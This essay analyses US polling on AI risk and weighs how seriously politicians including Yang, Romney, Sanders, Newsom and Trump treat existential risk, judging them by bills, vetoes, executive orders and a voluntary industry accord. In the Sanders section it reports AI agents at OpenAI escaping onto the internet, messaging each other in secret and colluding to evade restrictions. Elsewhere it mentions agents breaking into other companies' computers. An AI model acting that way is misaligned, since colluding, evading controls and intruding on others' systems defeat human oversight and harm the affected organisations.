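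There is better evidence on whether support for regulation survives an opposing argument. In August 2025, soon after the White House published a plan that opposed regulating AI, University of Maryland researchers gave survey respondents the case against regulation. CISSM's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that respondents were receptive to the argument that rules might harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured all five of the regulatory proposals before Congress that the survey covered. This bipartisan support looks fairly sturdy, though people might respond differently if they heard the argument from a leader they admire instead of a pollster.

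### The parties change places

Since 2021, Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, has asked Americans whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in late June 2026, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points, and found that 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% were equally both.

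The share who were more concerned had been 37% in 2021, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026). Nearly all of the increase came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the share rose from 38% to 52% while ChatGPT was becoming famous. It has since stayed between 50% and 52%, through three years in which AI improved enormously and hundreds of prominent people warned about it.

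While the total held steady, the two parties moved in opposite directions. In 2023, 59% of Republicans were more concerned than excited, compared with 46% of Democrats. By June 2025 the parties were nearly equal, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats, according to Pew Research Center (2025). The Democratic figure had been 31% in 2021. Colvin reports that in June 2026 Democrats were more likely than Republicans to be mainly concerned.

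Some effective altruists feared roughly this in 2019, when they argued that backing Yang might make AI safety a partisan cause, though it came later than they might have expected. In *How new issues become polarized*, Daniel Schiff, who also worked on the email experiment, examines this process using a survey of 129 state legislators and case studies of AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. He starts by observing that early AI policy appeared bipartisan.

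A likely cause of the gap that Pew measured is the change of president. Joe Biden was preparing to regulate AI in 2023, whereas Trump was promoting it by 2025. Coxon's resignation and Trump's "hoax" posts cannot have caused the gap, because Pew finished its survey more than two months earlier. Opinion of AI companies also divided by party. An Axios Harris poll described in The Washington Times (2026) found that Republicans and Democrats viewed the companies similarly in 2024. By May 2026 Republicans had grown more favourable, and Democrats had almost nothing good to say about them.

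This pattern would appear if voters took cues from a president or reacted against him, but polls can't separate that cause from everything else that changes between surveys. Democrats may have turned against AI companies because the companies' executives had grown close to Trump, or because of lost jobs and data centres.

The gap looks wider in a poll taken after the September alarm. In May, 59% of Democrats and 46% of Republicans were pessimistic about AI's long-term effect on society, a gap of 13 points (YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast*, 2026). Between 18 and 21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, a gap of 24 points between Democrats and Republicans (YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). These polls don't show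 that Trump's posts widened the gap, because they asked different questions, and Republicans could easily have been less ready than Democrats to say "very serious" in May as well.

### Worry, extinction and votes

Pew's question does not mention any particular danger. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, who pictured "a train of self-driving trucks" running up and down the motorway and said his main worry was losing his job. He and a researcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone would probably give Pew the same answer. Somebody who thinks AI will either cure cancer or end civilisation might choose "equally concerned and excited". Fear of extinction could therefore spread widely without changing Pew's figure.

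Other pollsters have asked about humanity directly. The Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* describes a survey in which 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said they believed AI would threaten the future of humanity. But "threaten" is a broad word. Most people who would agree that nuclear weapons threaten humanity's future don't expect to die in a nuclear war. People also tend to agree with statements that an interviewer puts to them. A question asking for the chance of extinction this century would be harder to answer but more informative.

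Democrats and Republicans seem to differ much less when pollsters ask what the government should do. The AP-NORC poll that Ortutay and Sanders report, published in October 2026, found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% at about the right speed and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten, including most Democrats and most Republicans, thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half gave the same importance to competing with China, which was Trump's main reason for developing AI quickly. Two-thirds disapproved of how he was handling AI, but few thought either party had an advantage on the issue.

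Other surveys found similar results. Two in three respondents told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little about AI, with almost no difference between the parties, according to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*. Just before the midterms, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a seven-country study, found that people who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to support regulating it, but political ideology made no difference.

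Republicans have become less worried than Democrats without becoming much less willing to regulate. The simplest explanation is that even slightly worried people want some rules, especially when the question does not mention what the rules would cost. Party loyalty may also affect general feelings about a subject before it affects opinions on policy. If so, Republican support for regulation could fall in the next few years as a delayed effect of Trump's use of the word "hoax".

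In the 2026 AP-NORC poll, respondents were about as likely to prioritise human control as protecting workers. This seems to conflict with Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, in which people thought immediate harms much more likely than existential ones. Some people may have changed their minds since 2024, after two years of much more capable systems. But the questions also differ, because a person can think a disaster unlikely and still want the government to prevent it. Respondents could equally have taken "human control" to mean that a doctor should be able to overrule a computer, rather than that AI should be kept from causing extinction.

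Few voters yet base their vote on AI. *Nine things on US voters' minds ahead of midterm elections* (Lange, 2026) gives registered voters' answers from a Reuters/Ipsos survey of 1,765 adults, conducted in the five days before the midterms. When asked to name the issue that would decide their vote, 48% chose the cost of living, 26% democratic norms and 13% immigration. In a separate question, which let respondents call any number of issues very important, 42% said limiting data centres was very important or the most important issue, and 38% said the same about keeping transgender girls and women out of women's sports.

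The 42% figure also concerns physical data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities of voters opposed having one built in their own community. Some of them may have feared what the AI running there would one day do. But PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that Americans in both parties had also grown more concerned over the previous year about AI's effect on the environment, and voters could oppose a data centre for that reason alone.

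In December 2026 Transformer published a poll headlined "Voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown", in the same series as Stokel-Walker's guide to the candidates. "Slowdown" could mean anything from the slower development that Mike Rogers asked for in Michigan to his opponent's proposed halt on frontier research, and a voter who likes the first might strongly oppose the second. Voters who want a slowdown can also still choose a candidate who opposes one, if they think that candidate will do more about fuel prices.

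## Rhetoric and substantive engagement: bills, votes and orders as a test of words

Voters who want the next president to slow AI down have to guess which candidates mean what they say. A politician can warn of human extinction in one sentence and never mention it again. Bills, vetoes and executive orders take more work, so they are usually better evidence of how seriously a politician takes the danger, though some are largely symbolic.

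### Why talk is weak evidence

In *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974), the political scientist David Mayhew asked how members of Congress would behave if they cared only about re-election. He expected them to spend much of their time on position-taking, which means making public statements to win approval, whether or not action follows. Voters can easily find out what a congresswoman says about guns or taxes, but they can rarely tell whether she personally changed the law, since she is one of 535 members. Saying popular things therefore helps her win re-election much more than the slow work of getting a bill passed.

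Mayhew counted votes as position-taking too, and the Senate's best-known vote on AI shows why. On 1 July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a plan to stop states from regulating AI. Ted Cruz, who had championed the plan, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose. Its opponents had spoken up for children, musicians and states' right to make their own laws. A senator who feared superintelligence would have voted the same way, so the vote is almost no help in identifying which senators had that fear.

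A statement is better evidence of what a politician believes if it would be harder to make without believing it. The economist Michael Spence explained this principle in 1973 using education. A degree can show an employer that an applicant is able, even if the course taught him nothing useful, provided that less able people find it harder to finish. We learn very little from a warning that a politician could give just as easily without believing it.

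An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that 20 of the 100 senators really fear extinction from AI. In a week when the subject is on every front page, perhaps 90% of them would say so in public, but so would 60% of the others, because it is popular. That makes 18 sincere warnings and 48 insincere ones, so the chance that a senator who gives the warning means it is 27%, little more than the original 20%. Now suppose that senators have to spend months on a difficult bill to show their concern, and that half of the sincere ones would do this but only 5% of the others. Ten sincere senators and four insincere ones would work on the bill, so the chance that any one of them is sincere is 71%.

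*The Legislative Legacy of Congressional Campaigns* (2011), by the political scientist Tracy Sulkin, gives some reason not to be too cynical about campaign promises. Sulkin compared the issues in congressional candidates' television advertisements with the bills they introduced and co-sponsored after they won, and found that winners who had campaigned on an issue were generally more active on it afterwards. Her finding may not apply to most warnings about AI, which have been single remarks rather than themes a candidate pays to repeat. Her measure is also limited because a member can introduce a bill simply to be seen doing it, the kind of behaviour Mayhew described.

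### Six questions

Six questions help to separate a serious statement about existential risk from a passing one:

- Is the danger human extinction, or something else?
- Is it the speaker's own view?
- Does the speaker explain how the harm would happen?
- Is there a policy that fits that harm?
- Did the speaker spend effort, money or political capital on it?
- Did the concern last?

It makes sense to establish first what a politician means, because Kamala Harris used "existential" for one man's loss of health insurance, and many politicians have only reported what Elon Musk thinks. How a politician explains the harm also matters, because the remedy depends on it. Labels on fake pictures are a good remedy for fraud, but they would do nothing about a system that resists shutdown. A politician who has thought about the problem will usually propose a remedy that fits the harm they describe.

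Dozens of politicians called for action in the week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, when doing so was easy and popular. A politician who had raised the subject when it was getting little attention, or who keeps working on it after the attention fades, is more likely to mean it.

Adding the answers up into a score would be a mistake. A politician whose first answer shows that he means terrorism may do very well on the other five questions, but that would show only that he is serious about terrorism. The table gives short answers for five politicians who have approached the subject in very different ways.

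| | Yang, 2021–2023 | Romney | Sanders | Newsom | Trump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction? | Sometimes; more often inequality | Mostly not: attacks with weapons of mass destruction | Yes | Catastrophes far short of it | Yes, but to deny it |
| Own view? | Yes | Yes | Yes, since spring 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| How it would happen | Companies race; little beyond that | AI helps people build weapons or attack computers | AI systems evade control and cooperate | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Accord deals with hacking by AI |
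| Policy that fits | Six-month pause; expert body | Licences for powerful models | Ban, pause, new agency, treaties | Published safety plans and incident reports | Voluntary audits |
| Cost | Very little | Staff time; no election to lose | Much time; some criticism | Some, with both industry and its critics | Little |
| Did it last? | On and off since 2018 | Eight months, until he retired | More than a year | Since 2024, with changes of direction | The Accord is two months old |

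### Yang after 2020

The donors who considered helping Andrew Yang in 2019 had little evidence beyond his website and his tweet about Nick Bostrom. A sceptic among them thought the tweet might only have been polite. That was a fair reading at the time, and Yang's later record mostly supports it.

He gave his fullest answers in the 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, in which he called himself "a little bit less concerned" about the singularity, the point at which AI might escape human control. He said people sometimes criticised him for this view. The interview is good evidence because he had no election coming up and was speaking to a friendly audience that would have liked him to be more worried. He did expect competition between companies to make AI worsen inequality. He also doubted that the government could supply any guardrails, because it "doesn't understand the stuff at all".

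His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that Yang had made automation real for people by talking about basic income, and could now get ahead of the public again by talking about a much larger transformation. Yang replied "Amen, Rob", then explained that his new project was to break the hold of the two main parties. When Wiblin asked why he seldom mentioned unlikely catastrophes, Yang said that he loved basic income partly because it dealt with "a problem of right now". He was enthusiastic about a proposal that AI companies give away profits above some enormous level, which would share out the money from advanced AI but would not make the technology safer.

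Yang's spending is more informative than his opinions. After the campaign he founded Humanity Forward, a lobbying group with a budget of several million dollars a year. He listed its causes as basic income and cash relief, democracy reform, cryptocurrency rules and a carbon tax. Its professional lobbyists were meeting congressional offices and could have asked for almost anything, but they were not asking for anything about AI. This is roughly what one would expect from Sulkin's research, since Yang had campaigned on giving people money and went on to work for that.

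When he suggested adding AI to the list, he described the new cause as "the incorporation of AI into society". That phrase fits retraining for truck drivers at least as well as it fits the alignment problem, and he presumably meant both.

The success of ChatGPT made him more outspoken. In April 2023 he said on television that AI could advance civilisation but "can also destroy us at the high end", according to Fox Business' *Former presidential candidate warns AI could ‘destroy us’*. He had signed the open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and he wanted a government body that dealt only with AI and understood its different uses. His reason was that the companies were in a race, with every incentive to go as fast as possible, and in those conditions "bad things are likely to happen".

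A pause is a sensible answer to a race, so his policy now fitted the harm better than the Department of Technology he proposed in 2019. But he was still vague about the harm. When a friend asked him for the worst that could happen, he mentioned an unwarranted military conflict, mass identity theft and fraudsters who imitate the voices of people's relatives. A war might kill millions, but banks and the police already deal with the other two. Signing the letter also carried little risk, because more than 1,000 other people had signed it.

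Yang seems to have sincerely believed that AI might destroy humanity, but never to have made that risk a priority. He repeated the idea over five years, usually when asked, and put his own time and money into other things.

### Romney's last bill

Mitt Romney, the Republican nominee for president in 2012, said much less about AI than Yang, but he produced a detailed plan. In April 2024, as a senator from Utah, he published a framework for dealing with "extreme" risks from AI, together with the Republican Jerry Moran, the Democrat Jack Reed and Angus King, an independent. They were concerned that AI might help someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or carry out devastating cyberattacks.

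The framework would have covered only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, which would have included the largest new systems and exempted almost all other developers. Companies that sold or rented very large amounts of computing hardware would have had to check who their customers were. Developers would have had to tell the government before training a model above that threshold, build in safeguards against the four dangers, and get a licence to release it. The senators left open whether a new agency or an existing department should issue the licences.

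That December they turned the framework into a bill, the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, with Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, as a fifth sponsor. It would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review the most powerful models. The title is an example of position-taking, since it mentions American dominance but not mass-casualty weapons, which were the bill's subject.

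Romney's framework was about people using AI as a weapon, which is mostly not an extinction risk, although an engineered virus could conceivably kill everyone. A test of whether a model can help a terrorist would not detect a model that was trying to avoid shutdown. The reporting rules would have been useful against both dangers, because a government has to know that a dangerous project exists before it can control it.

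Someone who judged Romney's plan only by its political risk to him would dismiss it, because he risked little. He had announced in September 2023 that he would not seek another term, so he had no votes to lose, and he introduced the bill about two weeks before he left office, when it had no chance of passing. It died when that Congress ended.

A politician who is about to retire has no votes to gain from position-taking. Mayhew's theory explains why a senator seeking re-election might pretend to care about AI, but not why a retiring senator like Mitt Romney of Utah would. Romney's remaining possible motives are genuine concern, the wishes of his colleagues or an interest in how history would remember him. His case shows that a signal that requires little sacrifice can still be fairly convincing if an insincere person would have had no motive to send it.

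His concern ended with his career and had little visible effect. The framework went to the Senate's four leaders on AI policy, whose own plan a month later gave most prominence to research funding.

### Sanders and the ban on superintelligence

Bernie Sanders has gone further than any other senator. On 3 September 2026 he and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced AI development in the meantime. They released the bill on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

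*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, is unusually clear about how AI would cause harm. It describes an incident at OpenAI in which more than 1,000 AI agents found their own way onto the internet, sent one another tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. One message read, "We should obey collective." OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The announcement also mentions viruses people had designed with AI, and warns of bioweapons that could kill tens of millions.

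Sanders had two mechanisms in mind, loss of control and biological attack, and he could point to early examples of both. The incident is evidence that AI systems can cooperate against their owner's wishes, but it does not show that they could defeat a determined government, or how the agents would get from secret messages to the end of humanity. Still, no earlier American politician had been able to give such a concrete account.

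Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, summarise what the bill would do:

- Nobody could develop or deploy a superintelligent system.
- Companies would have to stop advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules and a process for reviewing models.
- The agency, with a seat in the cabinet, would monitor the most advanced systems at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as evading shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence.
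- Individuals who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".
- The United States would seek international agreements, and use measures such as export controls, to prevent superintelligence anywhere.

This policy fits the danger well. The bill provides for monitoring during development, which matters because the OpenAI agents misbehaved inside the company, and a regulator who waited for a finished product would have been too late. The prison term resembles the existing penalties for building nuclear weapons without permission. The international provisions address the objection that China would carry on alone, though Congress can only tell American diplomats to seek a treaty, not make China sign one. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that Sanders compared the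 task to Ronald Reagan's nuclear negotiations with Mikhail Gorbachev.

The definition is the weakest part. The announcement describes systems that "surpass human intelligence", but the summary covers any system whose abilities "match or exceed" human ones across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. That describes artificial general intelligence, a lower bar than superintelligence. Given what AI agents could do by late 2026, a strict regulator might decide that companies were already selling banned products, while a lenient one could cite the simple things the same systems got wrong and decide that the ban was years from applying to anyone.

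The definition's second branch covers systems able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". This is much closer to what Sanders fears, but it is hard to test for safely. Developers also cannot be sure before training a model what it will be able to do, so Romney's framework used computing power as a rough substitute.

It is harder to say how much political risk the bill carried for Sanders. Cappelletti writes that it had little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress, and Sanders, at 85, is unlikely to run for president again. A cynic could reasonably call the bill position-taking, since polls suggest that a ban is popular and Sanders could demand one without having to administer it or defend it in a general election.

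On the other hand, he announced the ban five days before Coxon's resignation made the subject popular, and after nearly 20 possible presidential candidates had declined to endorse his call for a halt. He held public and private briefings, accepted criticism for inviting Chinese researchers, and attended a conference on AI alongside Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, which a progressive senator would not do to gain popularity. Several employees of the leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, who said that the most likely outcome on the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

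His record also goes back some way, although extinction has not always been at the centre of it:

| Date | What Sanders did | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Interview with Gizmodo | Jobs, then loss of control as other people's worry |
| February 2026 | Senate speech on AI | A profound technological revolution |
| March 2026 | Draft bill to stop the building of new data centres | Dangers of AI, including experts' warnings of catastrophe |
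| June 2026 | Bill for public ownership of half of the largest AI companies | Jobs, privacy and mental health |
| September 2026 | Bill to ban superintelligence | Loss of control |

In his speech *Artificial Intelligence*, Sanders (2026) told the Senate that the world was entering the most profound technological revolution in its history. His March draft of the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would have halted data center construction until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. The draft opens with a finding that "leading experts and industry leaders" had warned of catastrophic consequences.

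Sanders' June bill is hard to reconcile with the ban. According to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the bill would give the public a 50% stake in the largest AI companies. That stake would lose much of its value if the companies stopped developing their most advanced products, as he demanded in August, and a government that depended on the income would have a reason to let them continue. Sanders could answer that public owners would at least be able to order a halt. Both bills target the "Big Tech oligarchs", whom he had been attacking under other names for decades. His concern about AI may have lasted partly because it fits what he already believed about billionaires.

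The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, also deals with loss of control. It would require developers to submit powerful models to the Energy Department for testing before release. This rule is easier to apply because nobody would have to decide what counts as superintelligence.

### Newsom's veto, law and order

Unlike most of the other hopefuls, Gavin Newsom has had to decide whether AI safety bills became law. In September 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, which the California legislature had passed to prevent catastrophes caused by AI. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down completely and, from 2026, hire outside auditors. The bill would also have forbidden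 them to release a model with an unreasonable risk of causing "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a weapon the model helped someone make, or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack.

In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill judged models by their size. He argued that a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous, so a law about the largest ones could give people a false sense of security. He asked a group of experts to help him find a better approach.

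Newsom's argument about size is reasonable, but it was probably not his main reason. Anyone who really thought small models were as dangerous as large ones would want a broader law. Yet in 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations as the 2024 bill and keeps its strictest rules for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

SB 53 places a lighter burden on companies than SB 1047 would have. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who reveal dangers. It omits SB 1047's shutdown requirement, outside audits and ban on risky releases. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic endorsed SB 53. Newsom seems to have wanted a law that the industry would accept.

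SB 53 covers some of the dangers that worry people like Sanders. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The causes it lists include help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack that AI carries out with little human oversight, and a model that evades the control of its developer or user. Fifty deaths is far below extinction, but a company that has to look for signs of a model escaping control may find them before the danger is greater. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation, which is a trivial amount for OpenAI.

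On 18 September 2026, ten days after Coxon's resignation, Newsom signed an order to speed up a California law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies and for "kill switches", according to Colvin. SB 1047 had contained similar provisions on audits and shutdown. Newsom may have changed his mind after AI agents started breaking into other companies' computers, or noticed that the politics had changed. The order also required little of him, since the law already existed and he only had to tell officials to carry it out faster.

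Unlike Yang, Newsom has said little about human extinction, and his most quoted remark that month was a complaint about Washington. But he signed a law that imposes duties on the largest AI companies, which none of Yang's proposals has done.

### Trump's hoax and Trump's Accord

On 14 September 2026 Donald Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Fifteen days later he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his name for AI of every kind) with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI. The one-page pact, which Trump called "morally binding", provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

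The AI companies agreed to let independent auditors assess whether their systems worked as the designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). They also promised to try to ensure that their products did not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Both promises are effectively about alignment, and Trump signed the pact two weeks after he mocked the fear of machines escaping human control.

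The two positions can be reconciled, because a person can think it absurd that AI would kill everyone and still want it to stop breaking into other companies' computers, as it had recently done. On that reading, the Accord has nothing to do with existential risk, and Trump has denied one danger and addressed another. But the remedies overlap, because an auditor who looks for models that get into systems without permission is looking for some of the abilities an AI would need to escape.

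Trump gave up very little to get the Accord, since the alternative was regulation, which he had long resisted. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) notes that after revoking Biden's order on AI, he took more than 16 months to issue a fuller one of his own, in June 2026. The Accord came five weeks before the midterms, when 73% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos poll worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. It let him respond to this worry without upsetting the industry, whose executives were among his largest donors. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump.

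He did concede some ground on guardrails. In mid-September he had written that the only one AI needed was a strong and smart president, but by the end of the month he was praising four layers of other guardrails. The Accord also leaves room for tougher rules, since, as Basu points out, it refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it but called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

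Whether the Accord lasts will depend on the people who carry it out. On 4 October Trump put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*. The group had formally adopted its charter by the middle of the month (Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December it met the six companies and agreed the first dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

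| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Bring in minimum company standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members meet and check that it is keeping its promises | 31 January 2027 |

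These dates give the Accord some substance, because anyone can check in January whether each company has an auditor. They are also easy to meet. Stan points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. Each company will set its own minimum standards and hire its own auditor, who will want to keep the client. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies also promised to "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas", but an auditor who found a badly aligned model would have no power under the Accord to stop its release.

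The arrangement looks rather like the partnership between technology firms and government experts that Yang proposed in 2019. It has the same weakness, which is that officials discuss the risks with companies but the companies make the decisions.

Trump's case shows why it is hard to judge politicians by their deeds alone. He did more about AI safety in the last week of September than most of the senators who were warning of catastrophe, because he could summon the companies and the senators could not. A weak measure from a president can matter more than a strong bill from a senator in the minority. His action is still weak evidence of what he believes, though it fits his posts quite well, since he chose the lightest measure available.

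### Three objections

These questions may be unfair to people who spoke early, because nobody would start working on a detailed policy if politicians kept quiet until they had one. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon found that ideas often circulate in Washington for years before a crisis or an election gives them a chance of being adopted, and that people who keep raising them help others get used to them. Brad Sherman had no bill in 2000, and nobody could have written SB 53 in 2019, when companies did not yet publish plans for managing catastrophic risks.

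This objection is right, and a policy is best judged by what was possible at the time. A national commission was a respectable proposal in 2000, when hardly anyone in government had thought about the subject, but it would be a weak one now. Yang's Department of Technology also looks better by this standard, because a government that had hired some experts in 2021 would have been better prepared for ChatGPT. But the objection only explains why early talk can be useful, which doesn't show that a particular politician's talk was. Yang's warning barely spread beyond the people who already agreed with it, so it is hard to credit him with making later action easier for anyone.

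A second doubt is that a senator could sponsor a long bill on model evaluation without understanding the subject, because members of Congress seldom write their own bills. Sanders's data centre draft has the name of the Senate's Office of Legislative Counsel at the top. That office's lawyers turn senators' ideas into legal language, and aides, outside experts and fellows paid by foundations do much of the remaining work.

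A detailed bill is therefore better evidence about a politician's office than about the politician. It still reveals something about the politician's priorities, because staff are few and busy, and a senator who lets them spend months on AI is giving up their work on farm subsidies or veterans' hospitals. Unscripted answers are better evidence of what the politician understands. Yang's interview of about an hour with Wiblin is more revealing than his campaign website, where an aide may have written the sentence about Hawking and Musk. For most practical purposes the distinction doesn't matter much, since a law works equally well whether or not the governor who signed it understood it in detail.

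The most serious objection is that a detailed, costly and lasting policy can still be a bad one. Sanders's definition might outlaw products that millions of people use, or cover nothing. Licences of the kind Romney wanted might protect the largest companies from competition, as J. D. Vance would say. Newsom's defenders can argue that SB 1047 would have driven developers out of California without making anyone safer. A politician could do well on all six questions and still make the world more dangerous, for instance by stopping careful companies while careless ones continued abroad.

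The questions measure how serious a politician is about the risk, not whether the policy is wise, so rejecting the warning should not by itself count against a politician. Barack Obama set the danger aside in 2016, but he had thought about different kinds of AI and had a White House report to back him up. He had engaged with the subject, even if his timeline now looks too relaxed. In his posts, Trump reached a firmer conclusion with much less work and hardly addressed whether a very capable system could escape human control.
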